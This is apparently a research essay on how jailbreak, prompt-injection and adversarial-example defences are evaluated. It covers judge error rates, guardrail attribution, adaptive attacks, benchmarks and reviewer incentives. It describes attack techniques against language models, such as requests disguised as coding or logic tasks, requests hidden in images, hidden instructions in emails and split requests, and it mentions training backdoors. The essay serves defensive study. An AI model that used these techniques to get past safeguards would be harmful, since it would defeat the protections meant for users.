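A judge that errs in the same way on every model would distort every score, but it might still rank the models correctly. The ranking can be wrong when the judge makes different errors on different models, just as an image attack that is weaker against one defence can put the worse defence first. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true success rate and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The two error rates in the table follow from their other figures.

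| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful answers flagged | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks 14 points less safe, although the two are equally easy to break. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, but reporting both error rates for each system would, and would also allow a correction. Solving the earlier formula for α gives

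$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f},$$

which recovers 50% for both systems.

Their real example comes from a 2024 study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored the same jailbreak with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%. Haiku is therefore the safer model by the rule-based scores but much less safe than Sonnet by the ChatGPT scores. Without human labels, nobody can tell which ranking is right, but at least one judge must be badly wrong about Haiku, unless the two used quite different definitions of success.

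Judges can't correct for bad requests either. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2 came from a study that presented them as violations of AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team judged that only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that the models were failing to enforce the policy, but a helpful answer was appropriate for some of these requests.

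### Noise from the first stage to the last

Beyer and colleagues examined the whole evaluation process and found errors at every stage, starting with the small number of requests. Common collections contain 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 42% to 58%, without accounting for errors by the judge. Two attacks could differ by ten points in such a test by chance alone.

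Details of an attack's code can also change its measured success rate. Llama 2 begins each answer with an invisible space, which the standard software doesn't automatically add to the opening that GCG tries to make the model produce. When Beyer and colleagues accounted for the space, GCG succeeded on 91% of requests after 250 steps, and on 63% when they didn't. On Llama 3.1 8B, GCG's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and permitted characters. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, reduced it to 47%. A developer who tested a defence with a weaker version of the attack would get a better score without knowing why.

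In the last stage, two popular judges scored all 5,269,564 answers from ten attacks on 25 models. HarmBench's classifier gave higher success rates than StrongREJECT, which defines success more strictly. The gap matters because it varied. It reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, but was small for others. It differed widely even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model. This stage had no human labels, so it can't show which judge is right.

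Beyer and colleagues also re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its model o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had both an automated score and a human check. The figures are the share of 313 harmful requests that each model handled safely. The researchers estimated the automated scores by measuring a published chart.

| | Automated judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 87.5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.9% | 90% |
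| Chance of so large a gap if the models were equally safe | 0.4% | 38% |

The automated judge scored both models too harshly, but it lowered Claude's score by 11 points and o1's by less than five. This made an insignificant difference between the models look highly significant. Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's broader conclusions still hold, because they also rest on larger internal tests.

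They also present the case for accepting these flaws. Human labelling is too expensive at scale, judges are improving, and other fields have advanced with flawed measures. A small, noisy test can still detect a large effect, so it doesn't take a perfect judge to show that an attack's success rate has risen from almost zero to almost 100%. Small tests and imperfect judges are a problem for the many papers that compete over gaps of ten points or less.

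### Which part of the system refused

Even when a success rate is correct, readers can credit the wrong component for it. Many companies put a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests, in front of their language model. If the system refuses a harmful request, either model may be responsible. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counted the two kinds of refusal separately, which was easy because the guardrail always blocks requests with the same sentence.

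The researchers disguised harmful requests as programming tasks or formal logic problems and sent them to two open-weight models behind the WildGuard guardrail. A tester must then choose whether to give the guardrail the disguised message, which is all it would receive in use, or the plain request behind it, which the same benchmark stores. The researchers also put requests into images, which a text-only guardrail can't read. Results are counts per 100 requests.

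| What the guardrail reads | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised message | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

On one of the models, the programming disguise succeeded 57% of the time without a guardrail and 48% with one. When the test gave the guardrail the plain request instead of the disguised one, the rate fell to 1%. Removing the attacker's disguise therefore raised the defence's measured benefit from 9 percentage points to 56.

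The largest distortion involved ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. When an image is attached, ECSO asks the model whether its first answer was harmful and, if so, has it answer again from a written caption of the image. Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to trigger these steps. ECSO appeared to cut attack success on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 63 points when its internal prompts contained the plain request, but the cut was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, when they contained the disguised message.

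They had predicted that the plain text would help ECSO recognise harm. When they changed one slot at a time, changing the text in the harm check made no measurable difference. Most of the effect came from the step that writes the new answer, where the model was now answering the plain request instead of the attack. A third defence, SemanticSmooth, rewrites the incoming message several times. It cut the success rate of the programming disguise from 57% to 2%, whichever text filled its slot.

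The mistake is easy to make because the original ECSO code has only one field for the prompt and can't distinguish the attacker's message from the request behind it. Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in how other test programs and a popular benchmark store attacked prompts, but they found no published score that had been inflated as a result. Their evidence therefore establishes a risk but does little to show how often it has affected published results. The guardrail's share of refusals also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway.

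Attack success rates also don't measure how often a system refuses harmless requests, so a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. In the tests on Gemini models, the configuration with the best safety score refused between 74% and 100% of harmless requests.

### Checking both kinds of answer

Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 answers by hand. If 50 of 100 flagged answers prove harmful, the judge's precision is probably between 40% and 60%, so a reported success rate of 80% falls to between 32% and 48%.

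Which answers a team checks matters as much as how many. Checking answers flagged as successful attacks can only lower the attack's success rate, while checking the unflagged ones can only raise it. A team that checks only one of these groups may leave in errors that make its own attack or defence look better than it is. If neither group is checked, a reader can't treat the reported rate as an upper or lower limit on the true rate.

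## Fixed and adaptive tests of language-model defences

HarmBench, released in 2024, was an early attempt to give jailbreak research a common test. It combined a list of harmful requests with automated attacks and a classifier that scored the answers. JailbreakBench, from the same year, also published its attack prompts so that other teams could rerun them. Neither became a standard test for language models, as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a newer toolbox, notes that many studies still rely on custom code and that HarmBench doesn't check how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.

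A standard test could fix the protocol, the attacks or both. The protocol covers how researchers run and report the test, including what counts as success, how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges the answers. A common list of attacks specifies what the attacker does, sometimes down to the exact prompts. AutoAttack gave image researchers both, but its attacks still searched for each model's weak points, whereas a prompt written in advance stays the same whatever the defence.

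### Why language models are harder to test

Schwinn and colleagues fear that language-model research will repeat the history of image defences. They argue that researchers working on image defences concentrated on raising a target number and neglected rigorous, standardised measurement. In their view, this encouraged improvised defences that seemed effective until later tests exposed most of them, and a decade of work produced little measurable progress. This is a fair description of the many defences that scored well and then failed later tests, but it is too harsh on adversarial training, which made real progress on CIFAR-10, even if much of it came from more data and larger networks.

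They also compare the attacker's position in the image and language settings, and conclude that the problem is harder in the language setting. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in more detail. Their paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* in a workshop version, and *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* when it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The table summarises the differences they describe.

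| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A wrong label | A "harmful" answer, which has no formal definition |
| Allowed changes | Small ones, such as 8/255 per colour value | Usually any text, and sometimes changes to the model itself |
| Search for attacks | Follow the gradient of the loss | Text can't change gradually, and the loss only stands in for harm |
| Cost of the defence | Lost accuracy on one task | Lost usefulness across open-ended tasks |
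| Model under test | A fixed copy | Often a company's system that changes without notice |

The perturbation budget is missing for a reason. Researchers limit changes to an image because a large enough change can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which makes "dog" the right answer. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful however the request is worded, so there is no similar reason to limit changes to the request. But without a limit, researchers have no obvious way to compare two attacks fairly.

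Rando and colleagues conclude that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They argue that the problems are harder to solve partly because automated attacks were weak. People working by hand still found better attacks than any program did, so a developer couldn't rely on an automated search to test a new defence. The attack algorithms that agents wrote in *Claudini* suggest that this part of the argument is quickly becoming outdated. The lack of a formal definition of harm is a more lasting difficulty, because better attacks won't provide one.

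They also question whether preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images, since the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms and an attacker can split one harmful request into several questions that each look innocent. Some expect it to be easier because a language model only has to avoid certain answers, while an image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never give a cat that label. They argue that newer models may be harder to break with typical attacks while the worst case has barely improved.

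### A model that guards a key

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to work on smaller problems that they can measure properly. They propose datasets limited to a narrow kind of request, and stand-in goals that make success easy to check. In one example, the developer trains a model to withhold a key, and the attacker tries to extract it.

Using a secret key avoids most of the problems with judges. If the key is a random eight-digit number, 10,000 random guesses have only a 0.01% chance of including it, whereas a judge would probably flag at least one of 10,000 answers by mistake.

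A scoring program that looks only for the exact digits would miss a key that the model spelled out in words, and a defence that deleted those digits from every answer would get a perfect score. Rando and colleagues describe the same problem for harmful text, where a defence that filters its answers with the test's own judge is scored as safe by definition. Requiring the attacker to submit the key, with a limit on guesses, would close this loophole. The test would also have to include ordinary tasks, because a model that never answers anything would never reveal the key.

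The other proposals are to use open models and to set up community leaderboards. Open weights let everyone test the same model and allow white-box attacks. A company can change a closed system between tests, and outsiders would not know whether a lower attack success rate came from the defence under study or from an update.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that such tasks differ greatly from real threats. A key is a single string that the developer knows in advance, whereas dangerous knowledge is spread through what a model has learned, overlaps with useful knowledge, and has no exact wording to guard. A defence could therefore protect keys perfectly and do nothing to stop a model from giving harmful instructions.

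I think the objection only limits what we can conclude from a good score. If a model can't keep even one known string from a determined attacker, its developer has little reason to expect it to succeed on a vaguer task. Rando and colleagues say much the same about narrow problems in general, and compare them to small image perturbations. They ask researchers to state whether a paper aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, because a vague definition of harm is tolerable in the first case but much less so in the second.

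Some real threats already have a measurable goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that a language model reads while doing a task. If the hidden instructions tell the model to send a message, a tester can check whether it sent one. The attacker can still write anything, so having a clear measure of success doesn't make strong attacks easier to find.

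### When the attacker adapts

A fixed test set can be badly misleading even when its scoring is sound. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

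The near-zero figures may well have been correct for the attacks that the developers ran, but they do not measure robustness. Neither did the image detector's 98.5% detection rate on adversarial examples made without it in mind. The twelve language-model defences, like the thirteen image defences of 2020, were not a random sample of published work.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion, but several of them vary something besides adaptation. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li had one language model attack another in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw each reply and could change its approach, while the defender treated every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only the opening message was counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time with 15 rounds.

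An attacker given 15 rounds also gets 15 attempts. If each message independently had a 1% chance of working, the attacker would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, even without learning anything from the replies. Separating the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of learning would take a third condition, in which the attacker gets 15 attempts but never sees a reply.

The gap is larger in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which presents a new defence and re-tests older ones. For several of the older defences, attack success rates were low on 420 fixed cases but rose to as much as 50.0% under adaptive attack. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases, though, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 required too many resources. Those 40 came from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so part of the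 increase reflects harder cases. With 40 cases, a 50% rate also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

*MetaPI* (2026) reports that no existing defence it tested stayed both useful and secure under adaptive attack, although the defences had done well on earlier benchmarks. None of these studies isolates the effect of the attack as cleanly as a test on an image classifier in which only the attack changes. But they all found that defences did worse under adaptive attack, and the jump in attack success that Nasr and colleagues found, from near zero to above 90%, is too large to be explained by a few extra attempts or an unlucky sample.

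An adaptive test can still miss many successful attacks. When Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacking models, they had up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single model had found. The attacking models also refuse to write some attacks, as *Adaptive Adversaries* acknowledges, so a test that relies on them can miss attacks that a human would write.

Adaptive attacks can't replace fixed ones, because a defence could pass either kind of test and fail the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that attacks kept back during development show whether a defence generalises to cases its developers never saw. Adaptive attacks show whether the defence has just moved the weakness somewhere else.

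### Who will do the re-testing

In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues expected third-party re-tests like those of the image field to become rare for language models. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published a large one. Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The fourteen also included Carlini and Tramèr, two of the field's most experienced attackers, who had worked together on the 2020 re-test of image defences. The study may not refute the forecast, because it shows that such work is possible with well-funded companies and experienced attackers but doesn't show that a typical new defence will be re-tested.

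Smaller efforts are better evidence against the forecast. *PIArena* (2026) tested eight published prompt-injection defences on a shared set of tasks and attacks, using a small open model as the attacker. Together with *MetaPI* and the defence paper described above, it shows that re-testing continued in 2026 without a team of that size.

However, these studies are mostly by-products of other work. Teams have a reason to re-test old defences when they want to show that earlier benchmarks were too easy, or when they need something to compare a new defence with. *PIArena* also ran each defence with its default settings, which is fair and practical but less thorough than studying one defence until it breaks. The forecast looks wrong about re-tests with shared tools, but it may still prove right about slow, expensive attacks designed for a single defence. To find out, someone would have to count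 how many published defences outsiders ever attack in this way.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The most elaborate standard test so far comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, give each model the same harmful requests twice, once in plain form and once rewritten with a known jailbreak technique. The main result is the Resilience Gap, the drop in the share of acceptable answers:

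$$\text{RG}=\text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}.$$

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that don't break the benchmark's written safety standard. The paired design separates the attack's effect from how unsafe the model already was.

The benchmark fixes nearly every step. Its models are selected by a published rule based on download counts, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. It uses 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and attacks from a published classification of jailbreak techniques. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and again for how much practical help it gives. An answer that scores 2 on either scale usually counts as a violation. Each attack gets a single message, so none can gain from extra attempts.

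Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Some results by type of harm show why readers need both rates to interpret the gap.

| Type of harm | Unsafe, plain request | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
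| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Under attack, the models did about equally badly on violent crimes and sexual content, but the gap between the starting rate and the rate under attack differs by almost 18 points between the two categories because their starting rates were so different. Each starting rate is also based on only 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), so 1.56% is just three unsafe answers.

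The gap differed sharply between smaller and larger models. It was about 21 points for the three smaller models, so, given the overall average, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues offer several possible explanations, which they can't distinguish with their data: a model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, the judge may have failed to understand a disguised answer, or the model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused.

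If the average is near zero because models recognise the jailbreaks, it is the kind of result that adaptive testing has overturned elsewhere. The benchmark uses only known techniques and never adjusts them to the model under test. A model trained to spot published jailbreaks would get an excellent gap, but a new jailbreak might still work.

The headline figure also understates the risk because it averages over attacks, while a real attacker can try every technique and needs only one to work. If each of the eleven attacks in the results independently succeeded on 18.65% of requests, at least one would succeed on about 90% of them. Real attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 18.65%.

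### What the benchmark does to the pessimists' case

The benchmark partly addresses the complaint that nobody can define success. Nine people applied its written standard to the same 40 answers, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.88 (1 is perfect). They agreed less on the two underlying scales, at 0.54 and 0.63. Trained people with a detailed rulebook can reach similar verdicts, even if harm has no formal definition. The evidence is limited, though, because one person labelled the rest of the 859 answers used to calibrate the judge.

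It does much less to answer the complaint about evaluation. On the calibration answers, the automated judge missed 16.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of acceptable answers. Those rates can't hold for the benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, and it flagged 18.65% under attack. The calibration answers must have been harder to judge, so the judge's real error rates on the benchmark are unknown.

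The judge's errors can affect the gap between the two rates as well as the rates themselves. Suppose 5% of answers were truly unsafe in both conditions and the judge missed 16.4% of them. If it also wrongly flagged 7% of acceptable answers to plain requests and 15% of acceptable answers under attack, it would produce the whole 7.57-point gap even though the attacks had no effect. There is no evidence that this happened, but Maple and colleagues say that answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. They describe the release as a design study that will show which parts need improvement, and they warn against treating its rates as precise.

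Changing systems, which Rando and colleagues worried about, also caused a small problem for MLCommons. It had selected ten models but dropped two because the company hosting them changed its service before the tests were finished. The benchmark also does not address the difficulty of finding strong attacks, since it neither searches for new attacks nor allows a conversation of more than one message.

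### Which objections apply to which standard

The evidence against fixed test sets is a reason to avoid a common list of attacks. Researchers could still share a common protocol, which can govern adaptive attacks just as well as fixed ones.

| Objection | Common protocol | Common list of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adapt to the defence | Does not apply | Applies fully |
| Developers can train against the test | Applies to a known judge | Applies, less so if the list is secret |
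| Harm is hard to define and judge | Applies | Applies |
| Narrow tasks differ from real threats | Applies if it prescribes the task | Applies |

MLCommons keeps its exact attacks, rewritten requests and judge settings private, partly so that developers can't train against them. This prevents memorisation, but the attacks can still become outdated. Secrecy could also let errors go unnoticed for longer, because only authorised reviewers can examine the attacks. The mistakes in the attacks on stochastic activation pruning and "Ensemble everything everywhere" were found because outsiders or rivals could examine or reproduce the work.

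Adaptive tests need a common protocol more than fixed ones do, because each attack is different and only shared rules can make the results comparable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the scoring rule can change the results. They ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. It ranked last, at 2.7%, when a judge model looked for specific and convincing help. When they checked this attack's final answers from one of the models, 31 of 50 had only restated the request.

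The number of attempts also mattered. In the original set-up, one attack beat another by 32 points on the same model. When both were limited to five answers per request, the first attack trailed by 50 points, although the limit also changed how it searched. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that studies define success explicitly, allow each attack the same number of answers, validate their judges and report how often a model fails under repeated requests.

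Attacks that sample the same number of answers can require different amounts of effort, because one may spend hours preparing a single prompt while another sends thousands that each take little computation to produce. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the number of queries, the running time and the amount of computation, and separates the effort of finding a prompt from the effort of sampling answers. Readers can then compare attacks at equal effort, although these measurements don't replace the perturbation budget used in image research.

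A protocol should cover usefulness too. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier studies scored attacks by success rate alone. *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the published evidence does not support an overall ranking of defences, because the attackers' access and budgets differed from one defence to the next.

A standard attack could also search each model afresh, as AutoAttack does, and so avoid the worst weakness of prewritten prompts. In *Black-Box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, including Schwinn (2026), say that language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack yet, and propose one. Their attack adapts to a defence using only the defended model's answers, so it can also test systems whose weights are private. Even if it works as well as they report, it would remain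 a minimum test, like AutoAttack.

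## Evidence on what researchers are rewarded for

A strong attack can expose an inflated score only if someone runs it, and a defence's developers are usually best placed to do so. *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (Carlini, 2020) tries to explain why their evaluations so often fall short. Carlini had just spent two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen published defences, and had expected to find that evaluations had "undeniably" improved.

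### Carlini's account

Evaluations are weak partly because proper tests are hard, especially for people who trained in machine learning and never learned to think like an attacker. There is also a shortage of qualified reviewers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving between 50 and 100 new defences at a time. If a conference sent each of 80 papers to three reviewers chosen at random, and half of all reviewers could recognise a weak attack, then on average one paper in eight, or ten in total, would have no reviewer who could recognise one.

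Someone who has spent six months building a defence has little reason to try seriously to break it, because breaking it would leave them with nothing to publish. If the developers of thermometer encoding had themselves found that their adversarially trained model's robust accuracy was 30% and not 80%, they would have had no advance to announce.

Carlini blames weak evaluations on incentives and doesn't think anyone sets out to run a bad test. Good attacks take time, reviewers don't insist on them, and the most an author can get from one is a negative result. Carlini also blames reviewers' taste for sweeping claims. They tend to reject good papers that promise robustness only under a restricted threat model, while the papers they accept claim high accuracy against every kind of attacker. Carlini thinks any paper that claims this is wrong.

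Rewards could also distort the published record without changing how anyone works. Suppose 100 groups each build a defence that doesn't work. Eighty test theirs properly, find that it fails and drop it. The other twenty test theirs badly and submit it. Every submitted defence is then broken even though most of the groups were careful, so a high failure rate among published defences is poor evidence that most researchers are careless.

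### What the counts show

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-tested earlier ones. This ratio understates how many defences were checked, because one paper can re-test several. Carlini and Wagner, for example, had attacked ten detectors in a single paper. If every re-testing paper covered that many, one for every ten new defences would be enough to check them all.

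Later figures suggest that outsiders never got close to that. *AutoAdvExBench* found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence, but counted just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective by 2025. These figures can't give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the defences that outsiders attacked without success.

RobustML relied on volunteers to attack the defences listed on its website, but Croce and colleagues found that too few did. A volunteer had to get somebody else's code running and could expect little credit for it, so the shortage is equally consistent with too little reward and too much effort.

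Developers' own tests changed much more. Tramèr and colleagues estimated how many new defences had faced an adaptive attack by their developers:

| Year | Defences with an adaptive attack | What a re-attack study found |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Close to none | Five of ten detectors added no robustness, and the others helped little or only on simple images |
| 2018 | One third | Seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients |
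| 2020 | Nearly all | All thirteen defences were much weaker than reported |

The studies chose their targets differently, so the last column doesn't show that defences got worse. "Nearly all" also slightly overstates the result for the thirteen, because Carlini says three of them lacked a serious adaptive attack. Still, practice changed a great deal in three years without producing reliable scores. Some papers even argued at length that their defence did more than obstruct the attacker's search for adversarial examples, but Carlini found that it did only that.

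A reviewer can easily see whether a paper contains an adaptive attack, but only an expert can tell whether the attack is any good. If researchers respond to what reviewers check, adaptive attacks should become common but stay weak, and that is what happened. But the same thing would happen if researchers sincerely tried to break their own defences and didn't know how.

Considering attackers who adapt to a defence is less common in the neighbouring field of backdoor defence. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, examined 183 backdoor defences and found that about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. They also write that developers almost never run such tests, which contradicts their own count. The five attacks developers used most often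 all dated from 2021 or earlier, although some of the defences were as recent as 2025.

The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Security reviewers may demand more, but the sample had only 48 defences from security conferences and 133 from AI conferences, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Complaints that reviewers are too harsh

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues nearly the opposite, that the field rewards attacks too much. An attack paper needs to show only that one system fails under some conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, datasets and attackers while keeping the system useful, and a later attack can invalidate the result.

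Zhang counted 644 attacks and 518 defences among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security venues, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. Papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR included slightly more defences than attacks. Those three conferences had accepted all thirteen of the defences broken in 2020.

The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Counting duplicates, the reviews cited 787 attacks and 563 defences, or 1.4 to 1. Leaving out one review of black-box attacks lowers this to 1.1, and leaving out one review of certified robustness instead raises it to 1.9. Zhang also counts new ways to steal models or extract training data as attacks. The count is therefore consistent with the finding that re-tests of published defences were rare, because a field can produce many new attacks and still seldom check old defences.

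*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) raises the related worry that early failures have made the field "overly distrustful" of anything new. Its example is a defence that ICLR rejected in 2020 because reviewers considered it a simple extension of gradient masking. The paper takes no position on whether that defence worked, so the example doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong. The paper does point out that reviewers can't check results by experiment.

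Reviewers can also miss problems that are visible in the paper itself. IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre in 2024. According to Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, the paper contained mathematically impossible claims, and its own figures showed that the evaluation had gone wrong. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces the error to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The developers responded by adding a component that the original paper hadn't described, which contained a second bug.

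Rewards can influence which bugs go unfixed, even when the bugs are honest mistakes. A developer who gets a surprisingly low score will search the code for an error, but is less likely to do so after a surprisingly high score, because it looks like success. Reviewers who don't run the code have to judge by appearances, so they may well accept bad defences and reject good ones. Zhang and Carlini could therefore both be right about how reviewers behave.

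### Rival explanations

The inflated scores themselves say little about motive, so other facts have to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of tools | Evaluations become sound once good attacks exist | Developers tested the 2018 defences before BPDA existed | Known techniques were enough to break all thirteen defences in 2020 |
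| Lack of skill | Developers try and fail where experts succeed | Most of the thirteen had faced an adaptive attack | Students have broken published defences |
| Badly chosen problem | A false claim harms nobody, so few people check it | Real attackers seldom follow the small-change rules | Some defences under the same rules have survived years of attacks |
| Rewards | Researchers do what reviewers can see and stop there | Adaptive attacks became common but stayed weak | Some teams tested their own defences very thoroughly |

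A lack of tools explains the early failures much better than the later ones, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical". They suspected that developers had learned too little from earlier attack papers because those papers usually presented only the final, successful attack. Their paper sets out the hypotheses and experiments behind each attack so that developers can learn the method.

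Skill clearly matters in evaluating defences. In *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (2020), Carlini published every keystroke of a session in which he broke a defence due to appear at CCS, another leading security conference. It took him about two and a half hours, using code that the developers had shared. A shortage of time can't be the whole reason that developers with months to spare didn't find an attack that an expert found in an afternoon.

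The skill needed to evaluate a defence well may not be especially rare. In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini complained that the field kept publishing defences that were "broken by undergrads", even though researchers by then knew how to evaluate a defence correctly if they tried hard. If undergraduates can learn to do this, developers could learn it too, or ask someone who has. This suggests that weak evaluations have more to do with motivation than skill, though a remark in a talk is weak evidence of how often undergraduates break published defences.

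In the same talk, Carlini contrasts the field with symmetric-key cryptography, where researchers produced AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect". NIST chose AES through a public competition, so rival teams had a strong reason to attack each other's designs. That incentive may help explain the difference, but ciphers may also be easier to secure than image classifiers.

Carlini also asked of the usual image problem, in which an attacker may make only small changes to an image, "Who even is the adversary here?" If nobody relies on a defence, no customer complains when it fails, and only another researcher has a reason to attack it. A badly chosen problem could therefore make poor incentives worse. But the choice of problem doesn't explain why developers get the wrong answer to it, since the limits on changes are precise and a correct evaluation is possible.

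Qin's and Atzmon's teams both tested their own models well enough to report scores close to what AutoAttack later found. They worked in the same field as everyone else, so the field's rewards at most make researchers more likely to publish weak tests.

All of this evidence is expert testimony or simple counting, and much of it comes from the same few people. Carlini wrote the account of incentives, co-wrote the 2019 guidelines and the studies behind all three rows of the table on adaptive testing, and worked on *AutoAdvExBench*. These sources therefore support each other less than independent ones would. None of them surveyed authors about how long they spent attacking their own defences, or reviewers about what they had checked. Nor did anyone change the rewards for some researchers and compare them with others. The evidence makes it plausible that rewards kept weak evaluation going, but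 it doesn't show how much of the problem they caused.

### The same pattern in privacy research

Privacy research offers a partial check, because developers there also test their own defences and publish at many of the same conferences. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested four published defences and one common training technique. It used membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data.

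They found familiar faults in both the defences and their evaluations. HAMP, for instance, replaces the model's confidence in each class with random values in the same order. This hides the signal that standard attacks rely on, much as gradient masking hides the gradient. The original evaluations also used weak comparisons. The main alternative is DP-SGD, which protects records by adding noise during training. None of the five evaluations included a version of it with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the defences themselves reach at least 88%. When Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD to a similar accuracy, it leaked less than any of the five, though its mathematical guarantee was then too loose to be meaningful.

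Measured leakage rose about tenfold, partly because the attacks were stronger and partly because Aerni and colleagues looked at the most exposed records, whereas earlier tests had averaged over many. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, an attack that wrongly flagged 0.1% of outside images as training images identified 4% of the training images overall and the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The change of measure is reasonable, since the safety of most other records doesn't help someone whose record leaks. But it means the tenfold rise can't be used to estimate how weak the original attacks were.

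Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. In a model inversion attack, the attacker tries to recreate recognisable training images, here the faces of people that a classifier has learned to identify. The standard attack adjusts the output of a face-generating network until the classifier recognises the chosen person. Smith and colleagues kept the classifiers and the generator fixed and changed only the attack's loss and learning-rate settings, starting with steps ten times larger than usual.

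Each figure below is the share of reconstructed faces that a separate classifier matched to the right person. All the models use the same network design and were trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| Model | Standard attack | Best attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 1.18 times |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 1.16 times |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 2.18 times |
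| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.59 times |

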